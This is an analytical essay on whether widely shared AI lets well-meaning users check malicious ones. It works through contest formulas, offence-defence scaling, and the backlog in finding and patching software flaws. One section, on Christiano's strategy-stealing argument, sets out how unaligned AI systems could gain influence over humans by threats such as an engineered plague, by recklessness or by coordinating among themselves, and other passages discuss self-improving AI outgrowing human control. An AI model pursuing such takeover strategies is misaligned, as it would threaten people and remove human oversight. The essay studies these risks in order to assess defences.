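# Can AI in good hands stop AI in bad hands? Shared access, concentrated power and the advantage of small teams

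## The argument for sharing AI widely, and its premises

The same AI system can help people do harm and help them prevent it. A model that finds flaws in software can help a hospital's engineers fix them or help a thief steal the hospital's records. Companies and governments can reserve frontier models, the most capable at a given time, for a few careful holders. Or they can let nearly everyone have them, on the theory that the many people who mean well will then be able to check the few who do not. Wide sharing has had prominent advocates since at least 2015, including several people who founded or led companies that build the models. Advocates usually add that sharing prevents a single company or government from controlling the technology and using it to rule, and some add that it lets a handful of people compete with a corporation.

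### From OpenAI's launch to Zuckerberg's essay

OpenAI began as a response to Google. According to Isaacson (2023) in *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI*, Elon Musk learned at the end of 2013 that Google meant to buy DeepMind, an AI company in which he had invested. He tried to raise money to stop the deal because he did not want Google's Larry Page to control the technology. In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that people would almost certainly develop AI regardless, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first, in a form that "belongs to the world" (*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*). Over dinner the two men discussed whether it would be safer to have a few AI systems controlled by big corporations or many independent ones. They concluded that many would be safer because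 the systems would act as checks and balances on one another.

Elon Musk and Sam Altman explained the plan to the journalist Steven Levy when OpenAI launched in December 2015. Levy asked whether OpenAI would be empowering Dr. Evil if he used its work. In a reply that Alexander (2015) quotes at length in *Should AI Be Open?*, Altman said that humanity contains its villains because most people are good and act together, and that "many, many AIs" would stop the occasional bad actor in the same way. If there were instead a single AI vastly more powerful than anything else, nothing could counteract it if it went wrong or Dr. Evil got hold of it. Altman was therefore claiming that sharing AI is better than depending on one system, not that sharing is harmless. Musk gave Levy a shorter answer, which Greenspun copies from a biography of Musk in *Elon Musk and the founding of OpenAI*. He said the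 best defence against misuse is to "empower as many people as possible". OpenAI later retreated from openness, and in 2023 Musk complained that it had become "closed source" (Fortune, 2023).

The programmer George Hotz made the same case more bluntly in 2023. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for George Hotz*, he says he wants to "give intelligence to everybody", and he more or less accepts the comparison with the slogan about a good guy with a gun. His argument is about odds. If nine people in ten mean well, giving AI to one person picked at random carries a one-in-ten chance of a bad owner with no rival. If everyone gets it, some bad people will certainly have it, but good owners will outnumber them nine to one. Hotz thinks restricting AI would give worse odds than picking an owner at random, because in his experience power goes to the wrong people. He would respect someone who wanted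 nobody to have AI, but not someone who wanted only "the trusted authorities" to have it.

Hotz's host, Lex Fridman, pointed out that a small trusted group already controls nuclear weapons. Much of Hotz's argument depends on his reply that a nuclear weapon is no real defence against another, whereas an AI running on his own computer could recognise and filter out propaganda from an intelligence agency's bots.

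Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, argued for sharing AI widely in an interview with TIME in January 2024. He said one strategy was to keep the technology secret and hope that the bad guys don't get it. The other was to open it as widely as possible, so that progress is fast and the bad guys always trail behind. He preferred the second: "And then it's my good AI against your bad AI." He repeated the phrase when the interviewer, Billy Perrigo, asked about a person who builds an AI to dominate others. LeCun said smarter, good AIs would take it down, and compared their role to that of police and armies. Perrigo objected that police and armies have a monopoly on force, which nobody would have in a world of open AI. LeCun answered that the police keep their legal monopoly even though many Americans own very powerful weapons. Asked whether that was going well, he said that guns endangered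 North Americans far more than AI did.

Altman relied on good people outnumbering bad ones, while LeCun wants the good side to be ahead. LeCun did not explain in the interview how it stays ahead of people who can download the same model. He also favors openness because he expects people to get most of their information through AI assistants, and he thinks a few companies should not control all of it. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun* (2024), he ranks this concentration of power above every other danger from AI and agrees with Fridman that people are fundamentally good. He was still arguing for open-source AI in a 2026 keynote at the UN's Open Source Week, whose transcript Belshaw (2026) posted as *On the importance of Open Source AI*.

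On 10 August 2026, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, developed these remarks into something closer to a theory. In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* he calls balance of power "the foundation of safety". He argues that people's values conflict, so any single superintelligence (AI beyond human capacity) would have to favour some people's values over others', and no engineering could make it benevolent to everyone. Democracies handle such conflicts by letting people and institutions with competing interests check one another. Zuckerberg wants the same for AI, with as many agents as possible (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction), each working for a different person or business, and several frontier labs whose models have different values. On this view, the most dangerous thing a lab can do is train a powerful model and keep it for itself. In Axios'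 *Zuckerberg*, he says centralization worries him more than any of the specific risks others discuss.

Much of the essay's reasoning relies on three thought experiments. In each, superintelligence first has a single owner and is then given to everyone.

- If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would have an unfair advantage in court even when wrong on the merits. If everyone had one, courts would be fairer than they are today, when litigants often differ in skill and money.
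- One person with a cybersecurity superintelligence could break into almost any technical system. If everyone had one, all systems would become more secure than today, because the AI would help to harden and update every one of them.
- A single business with superintelligence would outcompete all others. If everyone had it, people could make things that are impossible now, and the economy would be more dynamic and spread its gains more broadly.

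Each example moves from one owner of AI to everyone owning it, but equal access works differently in each. In court, the two lawyers offset each other in front of a judge. In cybersecurity, safety comes from repairs that people make before an attack, so nobody has to oppose anybody. The market has no attacker, and equal access produces rivalry, which is supposed to produce prosperity. The market example links the claim that sharing AI protects people to the claim that it benefits the economy. Zuckerberg expects companies to become smaller and more numerous, with small numbers of people and their agents running businesses "at significant scale".

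Besides equality, his argument relies on defenders having greater resources. In the Meta essay, he writes that free societies let people own tools that can do harm, but that law enforcement and the military have more weapons and better intelligence. With AI, defenders would have more compute (computing power), so they could get more intelligence out of the same models, and in some cases they would also have better models. He also cites Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, which by his account relied on open models to patch vulnerabilities in responding to the July 2026 attack.

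Much of the early reaction concerned Zuckerberg's motives. The Week's *Meta*, a round-up of press comment, includes Dave Lee of Bloomberg, who thinks Meta lacks an all-powerful closed model only because it failed to build a competitive one. Adam Thierer of National Review welcomed some optimism. *Mark Zuckerberg's race to the bottom* (Yank-Jacobs, 2026) observes that Altman and Musk, the earlier advocates, have shifted and both called in September for "pacing" AI development, which Zuckerberg did not. None of this shows whether the argument is sound, because a company can profit from a true claim and a person can want both slower development and wide access to whatever exists.

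### Open-weight, closed and gated access

Advocates of sharing do not all want to share the same thing. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. This is broadly what LeCun and Zuckerberg mean by "open source" AI models. A current example is Muse Glimmer, whose weights Meta was opening as the essay came out, according to Axios. The developer cannot recall an open-weight model, because the copies are on other people's machines.

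Users can reach a closed model, such as the OpenAI models behind ChatGPT, only through its developer's service, where the developer can monitor requests, refuse some of them and cut off a customer. Perrigo wrote in 2024 that people can interact with such a model but cannot meaningfully change how it works internally.

Under gated access, a developer gives a capability only to vetted users, such as security teams, usually so that defenders have it before most attackers do. Zuckerberg himself proposes a form of gated access in which frontier labs would give the US government unfinished copies of new models, known as training checkpoints, along with engineers. Officials could then find and patch flaws in critical systems before the public gets the finished model. He presents this as a way to avoid delaying the release.

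According to a Carnegie Council discussion of AI governance with Elizabeth Seger, a system doesn't have to be either fully open or fully closed, and one rule doesn't have to cover every model. Developers can also release a model in stages or let outside programs send it requests. Much of the dispute is only about the most advanced models.

The advocates differ in how much they would share. Altman promised in 2015 that OpenAI's work would be open source and usable by everyone. Hotz thinks a company may keep its weights private as its product, though he would like it to publish its designs. Zuckerberg plans mainly to offer a free or cheap service to billions of people, along with some open models. He also promises a fully private mode in which even Meta could not see what a user's agent is doing. Meta could still train such an agent to refuse certain requests, but it could not check conversations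 for abuse, so it would lose some of the control that a closed model gives its developer.

### What would have to be true

The speakers agree more on their conclusion than on the argument for it. Altman and Hotz rely on good actors outnumbering bad ones, LeCun on good actors having a lead, and Zuckerberg on resources and competing interests. Their combined case has eight premises. Someone could reject one or two and keep the rest, and the last two could hold even if AI in good hands could not stop AI in bad hands.

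1. Most users mean well. All of the speakers assume this, and Hotz treats it as part of believing in democracy. How much protection a well-meaning majority gives depends on how many bad users it takes to do serious damage.

2. Good and bad actors reach parity, which means that attackers and defenders can use AI of about the same capability. Zuckerberg describes one way this could fail. An AI system that improves itself might come to command more effective intelligence than everyone else combined, even on a fraction of the world's compute.

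3. Defenders have more resources. This is separate from parity, because two people with the same model can run one copy of it or a million. The defenders whom Zuckerberg mentions first are the police and the military, but he also wants to secure what he calls the "long tail" of systems, and the owners of those systems need resources too.

4. Capability turns into defence as readily as into attack. Specialists speak of the offence-defence balance: how much a defender must spend to offset a given amount of spending by an attacker. Hotz's contrast between AI and nuclear weapons is a claim about this balance, and so is Zuckerberg's cybersecurity example.

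5. Defence arrives in time. Finding a vulnerability (a flaw that an attacker could use) protects nobody until someone writes a patch, the change that removes it, and people install that patch. Zuckerberg's confidence is mostly about the long run, when he expects AI to make most of the world's code verifiably secure; for the near term he asks for the early checkpoints. Alexander raised the question of timing within a week of OpenAI's launch, with a different danger in mind. He imagined a careful Dr. Good, who publishes her findings and goes on testing, and a careless Dr. Amoral, who downloads them and switches the machine on at once.

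6. The defenders' AI is itself trustworthy. The technical term is alignment, the degree to which an AI system pursues what its designers or users intend. LeCun told TIME that AI systems will be subservient because people set their goals. Zuckerberg's reasoning is that people won't adopt agents they distrust, so once billions of people use and scrutinise personal agents, developers will have solved alignment with individuals' interests. Alexander thought the whole exchange about Dr. Evil skipped this step. Levy and Altman were discussing who would use a superintelligent AI, and he doubted that anybody would be able to use one at all, in the sense of keeping control of it.

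7. Concentrated control would be worse. Concentration of power here means a state in which so few people control decisive capabilities that no one else can check them. This premise can support sharing almost by itself: Hotz says he will always take anarchy over tyranny, and a person with that preference could accept quite weak defences. Alexander went the other way. He asked which scenario the founders of OpenAI actually feared, and suggested that rivals and governments could restrain a dominant AI company much as they had restrained Microsoft. Even rule by a single company looked to him like a smaller evil than an AI that nobody controls.

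8. Small teams gain more than large firms. It is not enough for everyone to gain. If a company of ten people and a company of ten thousand both double their output per worker, the larger one is still a thousand times the size of the smaller. For AI to narrow the gap, it has to supply something that large firms already have and small ones lack, such as specialist staff, or remove some advantage that comes with size.

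## When equal capability protects, and when it does not

Suppose that AI makes every attacker and every defender ten times as effective. Advocates of wide sharing expect the defenders to be at least as safe as before, because there are more of them and they have more money. Whether they are right depends on how effort turns into success. Economists and strategists have studied several possible relationships between the two, and the same numbers lead to very different results depending on which one applies.

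### Ratios and differences

Economists describe lawsuits, elections and wars with contest success functions, formulas that take the effort on each side and give the probability that one side wins. In the simplest of them, an attacker who puts in A units of effort against a defender's D units succeeds with probability

A / (A + D)

With A = 1 and D = 4, the attack succeeds 20% of the time. If AI multiplies both efforts by ten, the probability is 10/50, still 20%. Only the ratio matters, so AI that both sides use equally leaves everyone as safe as before. But equal access does not guarantee equal use. If attackers become ten times as effective while a hospital's IT department becomes twice as effective, the probability rises to 10/18, or about 56%.

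Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, contrasts this ratio form with one in which the gap between the two efforts decides the outcome. Leaving out a constant that sets how much each unit of effort counts, the attack then succeeds with probability

1 / (1 + e^(D − A))

where e is about 2.718. With A = 1 and D = 4 that comes to about 5%. Multiply both efforts by ten and the gap grows from 3 units to 30, which brings the attacker's chance down to roughly one in ten trillion. This is the best case for sharing AI, but it works for whichever side is ahead. Had the attacker been the one with 4 units, the same multiplication would have made the attack almost certain to succeed. When the two sides are exactly equal, both formulas give 50% before and after.

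Hirshleifer wanted a formula that could explain surrender and peace. Under the ratio form, a side that commits no resources loses everything if its opponent commits any, so neither side would ever disarm. He thinks the ratio form fits a uniform battlefield with full information and weapons that don't lose effectiveness, while the difference form fits places where the loser can hide and the winner gets tired or distracted. It isn't obvious which form fits an AI-assisted attack. Software doesn't get tired and a neglected server on the public internet is easy to find, which favors the ratio form, but an intruder often knows little about the network behind the server, which favors the difference form. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists factors that could shift the balance between offense and defense, including how broad, adaptable and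 accessible a capability is, but leaves measuring them to future research.

### Many targets and many attempts

Both calculations assume that the defender can use all its resources against the attack. Usually, though, the attacker chooses where to strike. If the defender has to spread its 4 units evenly over 100 targets, each gets 0.04 units, and an attacker who brings 1 unit to any one of them wins with probability 1/1.04, about 96%. The defender still has four times the attacker's resources in total, but it would need 400 units to bring the attacker's chance back down to 20% at every target.

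| | One target | One target, both efforts ×10 | One of 100 targets | One of 100 targets, both efforts ×10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio form | 20% | 20% | 96% | 96% |
| Difference form | 5% | almost 0 | 72% | 99.99% |

Under the difference form, multiplying both sides' strength by the same factor makes attacks on a single well-defended target almost always fail, but makes attacks on a thinly defended one almost certain to succeed. The attacker can be stronger at the target it chooses even though the defender is stronger overall.

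Defenders can avoid this problem if they can pool their effort. If all 100 targets run the same program and the 4 units go into securing it, all 4 units protect each target, and the ratio form gives 20% again. Software suits this kind of pooling because a repair takes almost no effort to copy, although it protects only the owners who install it. However, an attack that defeats the shared program works against all 100 targets.

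The number of attempts matters as much as the number of targets. Suppose that defences stop any single attempt with probability 0.999. The chance that they stop all of 10,000 attempts is 0.999 to the power of 10,000, or about 0.005%. If they stop each attempt with probability 0.99999, the chance is about 90%. A tenfold increase in attempts therefore requires roughly a tenfold cut in the failure rate to keep the same chance of stopping them all. A service with a billion users would face 10,000 attempts if one user in 100,000 tried once. Hotz's nine good owners for every bad one help only if they make each attempt less likely to succeed or deter people from trying.

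How much this matters depends on how much harm a single success does. If defences stop each attempt with probability 0.999, about ten of the 10,000 attempts get through. If each is a card fraud that costs a bank $500, the bank loses $5,000, which it can absorb. If one success could kill millions of people, those ten could be catastrophic even though defences stopped the other 9,990. Altman's claim that many good AIs would stop the occasional bad actor is therefore much more plausible for harms that people can recover from.

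The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, but real attempts are often connected. If 10,000 people download the same model and try the same trick, and the defences either stop that trick or don't, there is a 99.9% chance that nobody succeeds and a 0.1% chance that everybody does. The average is still ten successes. Attackers who learn from failures improve the odds of later attempts, and police who make arrests after a failed attempt reduce the number of later ones. The 0.005% figure is therefore an illustration of how repeated small risks add up, not a forecast.

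### Weakest links and best shots

Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that the level of many shared goods depends on a single contribution, which is the smallest under a weakest-link rule and the largest under a best-shot rule. A well-meaning majority sounds protective because people tend to imagine safety as the sum of everyone's contributions. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, illustrates all three cases with a city's defences. The strength of a wall may depend on the combined work of its builders. If the wall varies in height, the lowest point decides whether the enemy gets in. If there are several walls, one behind another, only the highest matters.

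If ten people contribute efforts of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10, the total is 55, the minimum 1 and the maximum 10. If an eleventh person contributes half a unit, the total rises to 55.5 and the maximum stays at 10, but the minimum falls to 0.5. Varian shows more generally that when people weigh their own costs against their own benefits, and costs differ from person to person, adding people makes a system more reliable if reliability depends on total effort and less reliable if it depends on the weakest link.

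When protection depends on everyone's combined effort, people can free ride. In Varian's model, the person with the most to gain relative to the cost does all the work, everyone else does nothing, and the total effort is less than would be best for the group. Even a million well-meaning people may therefore contribute only one person's effort. In weakest-link systems, nobody gains by exceeding the effort of the person who cares least. Varian finds that making people pay for the damage is generally not enough in that case. A court has to set a standard of care and charge those who fall below it.

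AI security includes all of these cases. Finding a flaw in a widely used program is close to a best-shot problem. One capable finder is enough if everyone gets the repair, so there is no particular reason to equip everybody. Keeping intruders out of a company whose suppliers all have access to its network is closer to a weakest-link problem. Zuckerberg's wish to secure the "long tail" of systems makes sense there, but even the least attentive supplier has to use the AI, and giving suppliers access to it doesn't ensure that.

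Varian also adds an adversary. Each side weighs the cost of effort against the value of its goal, which is keeping the system working for the defender and making it fail for the attacker. If the defender's ratio of cost to benefit is lower, the attacker gives up and the defender makes just enough effort to deter further attacks. If the attacker's ratio is lower, the attacker keeps trying and the defender has to make as much effort as it can. AI that cuts both sides' costs by the same factor doesn't change which ratio is lower. How much each side values the outcome can then matter more than their tools, and an attacker who badly wants a single success is hard to discourage by making everyone more capable.

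### Why growth can favour attack first and defence later

Strategists often express the offence-defence balance as a single number. If an attacker must spend $3 million to defeat a defender who has spent $1 million, the balance is 3:1. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) point out in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that a fixed number implies $6 million would be just enough to defeat a defender who has spent $2 million. They think the balance often changes as both sides spend more, and they call that change scaling.

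For example, if a defender can afford to wall off only half of a border, the attacker can go around the wall, so doubling its length makes it far more than twice as useful. Garfinkel and Dafoe's historical example is the Maginot Line, the fortifications that France built along part of its eastern border. Germany invaded around the end of the line in 1940. France apparently hadn't extended it in large part because of the cost, so France might have done better if both countries had had twice the resources.

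They apply the same reasoning to zero-days, vulnerabilities that an attacker knows about and the software's developers and users do not. Suppose that a system contains N vulnerabilities, that one unit of effort finds one of them, and that the two sides search at random. As long as neither side has found everything, the attacker can expect to hold

A × (1 − D/N)

zero-days. The attacker finds A flaws, and the term in brackets is the share that the defender has missed. Take 100 flaws and the same efforts as before, A = 1 and D = 4. The attacker ends up with 0.96 zero-days on average. If AI multiplies both efforts by ten, the attacker finds 10 flaws and the defender misses 60% of them, leaving 6 zero-days. Multiply the original efforts by 25 instead and the defender finds all 100 flaws, so the attacker has none. Defenders with a permanent fourfold advantage are worse off for a while and then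 completely safe. Equal efforts follow the same path more slowly: 10 units each leave 9 zero-days, 50 units leave 25, 90 units leave 9 again, and 100 leave none.

Early on, the attacker benefits from the difference between what the two sides happen to find. Later the defender runs out of things to miss. Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together are enough to produce this pattern:

- a defender who covers a point fully can hold it;
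- with enough investment, the defender can cover every point;
- with less investment, the attacker can find gaps;
- the attack as a whole fails if it fails at every point, and gets somewhere if it succeeds at even one.

Their analysis of missile defence shows what happens when the defender probably can't cover every point. Imagine a warship that fires two interceptors at each incoming missile. Each interceptor has a 50% chance of hitting its missile, and each missile that survives has an 80% chance of hitting the ship. Ten missiles produce two hits on average and a hundred produce twenty, so the ship is worse off in a larger attack even though the ratio of interceptors to missiles stays the same. Unlimited interceptors might not help, because they would get in one another's way. For swarms of armed drones, the authors think an eventual advantage for defence is plausible but far from certain.

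The zero-day model supports Zuckerberg's long-run optimism about software, but it also gives a reason to worry about the years in between. It assumes that nobody adds new flaws during the search. In practice programmers do, so defenders have to find flaws faster than programmers create them. The model also treats everyone who wants a flaw fixed as one defender, and a flaw stops being a zero-day as soon as that defender finds it. However, automated tools may tend to find the same flaws for everybody, which would help defenders, so Garfinkel and Dafoe call the short-term effect of automation ambiguous. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) observes that their result has practical relevance only if companies invest in defence, because a company that spends nothing on it will lose to any attacker who spends something.

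The value of publishing information varies for related reasons. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) recounts the legal scholar Peter Swire's argument that publishing a program's code tends to help its defenders, because flaws are hard to keep secret anyway and programmers who learn of a flaw can change the code. By contrast, an army doesn't publish a map of its minefields, because outsiders have little to teach it. The history of open-source software is therefore decent evidence about software, but little evidence about areas where learning of a weakness doesn't help anyone remove it.

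### Copying the other side's strategy

Research on AI alignment includes a more careful version of Altman's argument from the good majority. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Paul Christiano (2019) imagines that AI systems with goals of their own control 1% of the world's resources and humans control the other 99%. An argument by the researcher Jessica Taylor suggests that the humans can expect to keep about 99% of the influence over the future. If the humans are divided into 99 equal groups, each group has as many resources as the AI systems. If every group can also do whatever the AI systems do, each should end up with as much influence as they have, which gives the humans 99% in total.

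The argument depends on what Christiano calls the strategy-stealing assumption. Under this assumption, for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a human group of similar size has an analogous strategy that captures a similar amount of flexible influence. "Flexible" means that the humans can decide later how to use it, since they don't yet know what they want in the long run. Making money is easy to copy because an aligned AI can do exactly what the unaligned one does and put the proceeds in a different bank account.

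Christiano lists eleven ways in which the assumption could fail. He considers alignment the most important. If people can build capable AI but can't make it pursue their goals, then building a very capable AI is a good strategy only for someone who happens to want what such systems end up pursuing. Several of his other failures concern things that one side can do and the other can't, or won't:

- *Fragility.* Humans need to stay alive and an AI may not, so the AI can threaten them with an engineered plague and they have no equivalent threat. Humans are also open to persuasion, and an AI that serves them becomes vulnerable through them.
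- *Threats.* A group with 1% of the power could threaten to destroy the world unless it gets half. The other 99% can't copy that, because they would be threatening what they want to keep.
- *Recklessness.* Someone who doesn't mind a risk of catastrophe can use productive but dangerous methods that careful people avoid.
- *Coordination.* AI systems with goals that are easy to state precisely might merge their efforts more efficiently than humans, who have to build institutions for sharing power.
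- *Other preferences.* If the AI spends everything on long-run influence and the humans spend a tenth of what they have, the AI could end up with around 10% of the influence instead of 1%.

He concludes that the assumption "isn't really true" but is close enough to use as a starting point. On the forum where he published it, 23 readers recorded a probability that it is a good enough approximation, and 18 of them gave less than 50%, though this was a small, self-selected group. In the comments, the researcher Wei Dai objected that people may be unable to copy a subtle strategy because they don't understand it. He also saw a tension between making an AI respect its users' wishes, even mistaken ones, and making it competitive with systems free of that constraint.

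Christiano was writing about unaligned AI, but an unscrupulous human with a capable tool could also make threats or act recklessly. Both possibilities weaken the idea that a good actor can always counter a bad one by having the same capability. Christiano notes that a large majority can also stop the minority directly. Police do this, and it is probably the better model of good AI stopping bad AI. It requires the majority to find out what the minority is doing, and to have the means and the will to act in time.

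### Inventions that a majority cannot offset

Alexander opened his 2015 essay on OpenAI with a parable about parity. In the 1920s, some powerful people worry that one nation will get the atomic bomb first and rule the world. They discover a bomb that needs no uranium and that anyone can build from the parts of a Model T Ford, but a slight mistake in building it blows up the hemisphere. They send the instructions to every household so that nobody can have a monopoly, and both hemispheres are destroyed within a week.

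Everyone in the story has equal capability, and most people presumably mean well. The result follows from the bomb, which protects nobody and lets a careless person do unlimited damage. Unlike the bomb, AI has many protective uses, so the parable shows only that equal capability is not enough. Alexander's case that AI resembles the bomb rests on two further claims. He argues that there will be a hard takeoff, in which AI goes from the intelligence of a cow to far beyond human ability within, say, a month, and that such an AI would be very hard to control without long preparation. If both are true, publishing AI research lets someone like his careless Dr. Amoral set the pace of development.

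He accepted that the case for openness looks much stronger if AI develops slowly and remains easy to control. Many systems would then have similar abilities, and the main worry would be who controls them. A critic who doubts a sudden takeoff can therefore reject his conclusion without finding an error in his logic. But a slow start doesn't guarantee that abilities stay similar, since Zuckerberg himself discusses a self-improving AI that could outgrow everyone else combined.

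The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised the problem in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been beneficial or mixed, but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. In his best-known example, physics turned out differently and a nuclear explosion requires only glass, metal and a battery. A tiny fraction of people would want to use such a device, which is still a lot of people in a population of billions. The earlier calculation with 10,000 attempts applies here too, but to a harm nobody can recover from.

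Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably prevent individuals from doing things that nearly everyone condemns, the world can't reliably solve global coordination problems, and people have a wide range of motives. He didn't claim to have shown that a technology this destructive is possible. The remedies he examines include extremely effective policing and surveillance, along with stronger global governance. These carry a danger of tyranny, the same danger that leads many people to favour wide access.

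In practice, people disagree about which technologies are like this. Malware that steals card numbers plainly isn't. Biological weapons are the usual candidate, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites one study suggesting that offence currently has the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it.

### Defensive acceleration

In *My techno-optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed an alternative to both spreading every capability and policing everyone. He called it d/acc, where "acc" stands for acceleration and "d" mainly for defence, though he also connects it with decentralisation and democracy. He argued that people should deliberately build technologies that make defence easier, rather than speed up or slow down all technology. His examples include secure hardware, mathematical proofs that software behaves as intended,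 cleaner indoor air to protect against disease, and tools that let users correct misleading posts. Many of these protect people without anyone having to decide in advance who the good guys are.

In terms of the contest formulas, Buterin wants to make each unit of defensive effort more effective. Strengthening both sides equally leaves the attacker's chance of success at 20% in the ratio form. If defensive effort becomes ten times as effective and attackers stay as they are, 1/(1 + 4) becomes 1/(1 + 40), and the attacker's chance falls to about 2%. For the defender who has to cover 100 targets, the same change lowers the attacker's chance from 96% to 71%, and defence would have to become a hundred times as effective to bring it down to 20%. For the 10,000 attempts, the aim would be to raise the success rate of each defence from 0.999 to 0.99999 without restricting the attackers' tools.

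*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), an academic paper, similarly recommends technology and policy that push the balance towards defence, whichever side is ahead. It argues that there is little use in declaring that one side has the advantage, because people use "offence-defence balance" to mean several things, including the temptation to attack, the amount of damage and the difficulty of an operation.

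Defensive tools often have offensive uses. *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of software that detects vulnerabilities, which attackers can use to find their way in. Reducing an extreme offensive advantage to a moderate one could also leave states worse off, if the model in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* is right. In the model, two states choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a large advantage and worst when offence has a moderate one, because they then need large arsenals to keep the peace and fight large wars when it fails. When offence has a very large advantage, war is likely but tends to be shorter and cheaper. The model describes rival states, though, so it doesn't directly apply to a state facing criminals.

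The more serious problem is that protective technology takes years to build and longer to install, while a dangerous capability can spread as soon as somebody publishes it. In a follow-up essay in January 2025, Buterin accepted that defensive technology may not be enough if superintelligence arrives quickly. He considered legal liability and, if that proved too weak, a way of sharply reducing the world's available computing power for a year or two. d/acc is therefore a partial reply to Bostrom, because it describes what to build but needs some other measure to allow enough time to build it.

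### Will defenders have more compute?

Zuckerberg's answer to the problem of equal capability is that it won't really be equal, because defenders will have more compute. He gives no figures in the Meta essay. If we compare total compute, the claim is likely to be true when the attackers are criminals, since governments, cloud companies and law-abiding businesses own far more hardware than criminals do. It is much less clear whether the claim holds when the attacker is another government.

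Total compute is the wrong measure for many of the cases above. An attacker with 1 unit beats a defender with 4 when the 4 are spread over 100 targets. The compute Zuckerberg has in mind belongs largely to the police, the military and the frontier labs, while the many smaller systems belong to clinics, schools and small firms. For his claim to hold for them, somebody has to use compute on their behalf, perhaps by securing the software they share. His proposal to give the government early copies of new models focuses on critical infrastructure. Beyond a free tier, he plans to sell compute through an auction that allocates it to the uses people value most. A criminal who expects a large ransom might pay more than a school that doesn't expect to be attacked.

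It must also be possible to turn more compute into protection. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) argues that some capabilities may favour offence so strongly that better models and more copies of them won't be enough for defence. Even a very capable protein-prediction model might not easily find a cure for a poison designed with a weaker model. The paper adds that performance in a field may approach a ceiling. The leaders then lose most of their advantage in quality, and safety depends on whether the capability favours attack or defence.

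Zuckerberg himself raises the hardest case for his claim, a self-improving AI that might find ways to get a hundred times as much intelligence from each gigawatt of power. With that gain, a system running on 1% of the world's compute would have slightly more effective compute than the other 99% combined. He wants Meta, other labs and cloud companies to prevent this by building enough capacity to keep up in self-improvement while committing the large majority of it to people's own goals. But he also says any lab that doesn't devote a substantial amount of compute to self-improvement will fall behind. Each lab would therefore have a reason to move compute away from its users, and the defenders' advantage would last only as long as the labs resisted doing so.

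## Finding and fixing software flaws

The case for sharing AI is strongest in cybersecurity, because one repair can protect everyone who installs it. If AI in good hands can't stay ahead of AI in bad hands here, it probably won't in fields where each target needs a separate defence. But defenders have to do the whole job of repair quickly, and AI speeds up some parts far more than others.

### The five stages of a repair

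AI speeds up the first step, finding a flaw, for both attackers and defenders, but defenders usually have better access to the software. A software company can give an AI system its complete source code and let it run even destructive tests on a private copy, while an outsider often has only the finished program. That advantage mostly disappears with open-source software, whose code anybody can read. Attackers also have a smaller task, because one usable flaw may be enough to get in, while defenders want to find them all.

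The finder then reports the flaw to the program's maintainers. AI helps the finder write many more reports, but the maintainers still have to work out which ones are real. According to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the maintainers of curl, a very widely used data-transfer program, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from a free scanner that the AI company Anthropic runs. They confirmed six as low-severity flaws and had nine left to assess. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* attributes the closure of curl's bug-reporting programme, and of another run through the company HackerOne, to such backlogs. Attackers skip this stage because they can try a flaw themselves, without having to convince anybody that it is real.

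Defenders have an advantage in patching because they have the right to change the code. AI can draft a repair quickly, and an attacker usually cannot prevent the fix. Someone who knows the program still has to decide whether the repair is correct and whether anything else relied on the old behaviour.

Testing is slower, and attackers again have less of it to do. An attacker whose tool crashes one machine can try another, but a bank can't take that risk with its customers' accounts. Yuval Itzchakov, chief technology officer of the security firm A Security, says in The Straits Times' *Patching in the AI age* (2026) that emergency patches now go into core infrastructure within hours, often without the full round of tests, and that they change components everything else depends on.

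Installing patches was already the weak point before AI-assisted discoveries surged in 2026. According to CyberScoop, Verizon's annual study of data breaches covered more than 13,000 organisations in 2025. They fully repaired 26% of the flaws in a US government catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to use, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time to patch such a flaw completely rose from 32 days to 43. Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, writes that defenders are working harder than ever and still falling behind. His employer, Qualys, supplied over a billion patching records for the study and sells tools for managing vulnerabilities, so it stands to gain if the problem looks serious.

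The Center for Internet Security adds that the median organisation in Verizon's study faced roughly 50% more critical flaws than the year before. An organisation that repaired 38% of 11 flaws would have fixed about four. With 50% more flaws and a repair rate of 26%, it would again have fixed about four. This calculation is rough because it mixes a median with an overall percentage, but it suggests that organisations can repair a fairly fixed number of flaws and that further discoveries mostly add to the backlog.

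Delay in installing a patch is risky because a published patch shows attackers where the flaw was, and AI can help them work out how to exploit it. Attackers also move faster when somebody publishes proof-of-concept code, which demonstrates that a flaw is usable. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *‘This, I’m sorry to say, is just the opening chapter’* that the security firm CrowdStrike found 88% of the exploitation that used such code came within 48 hours of its release. Some old systems never get a patch.

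### Flaws found against flaws fixed

DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, designed its AI Cyber Challenge around both finding and patching software flaws. In the August 2025 final, seven teams entered systems that had to work without human help on real open-source programs in which the organisers had planted flaws. DARPA reported that the systems found 54 planted flaws and patched 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted and supplied 11 patches for flaws of this kind. The average cost was about $152 per task.

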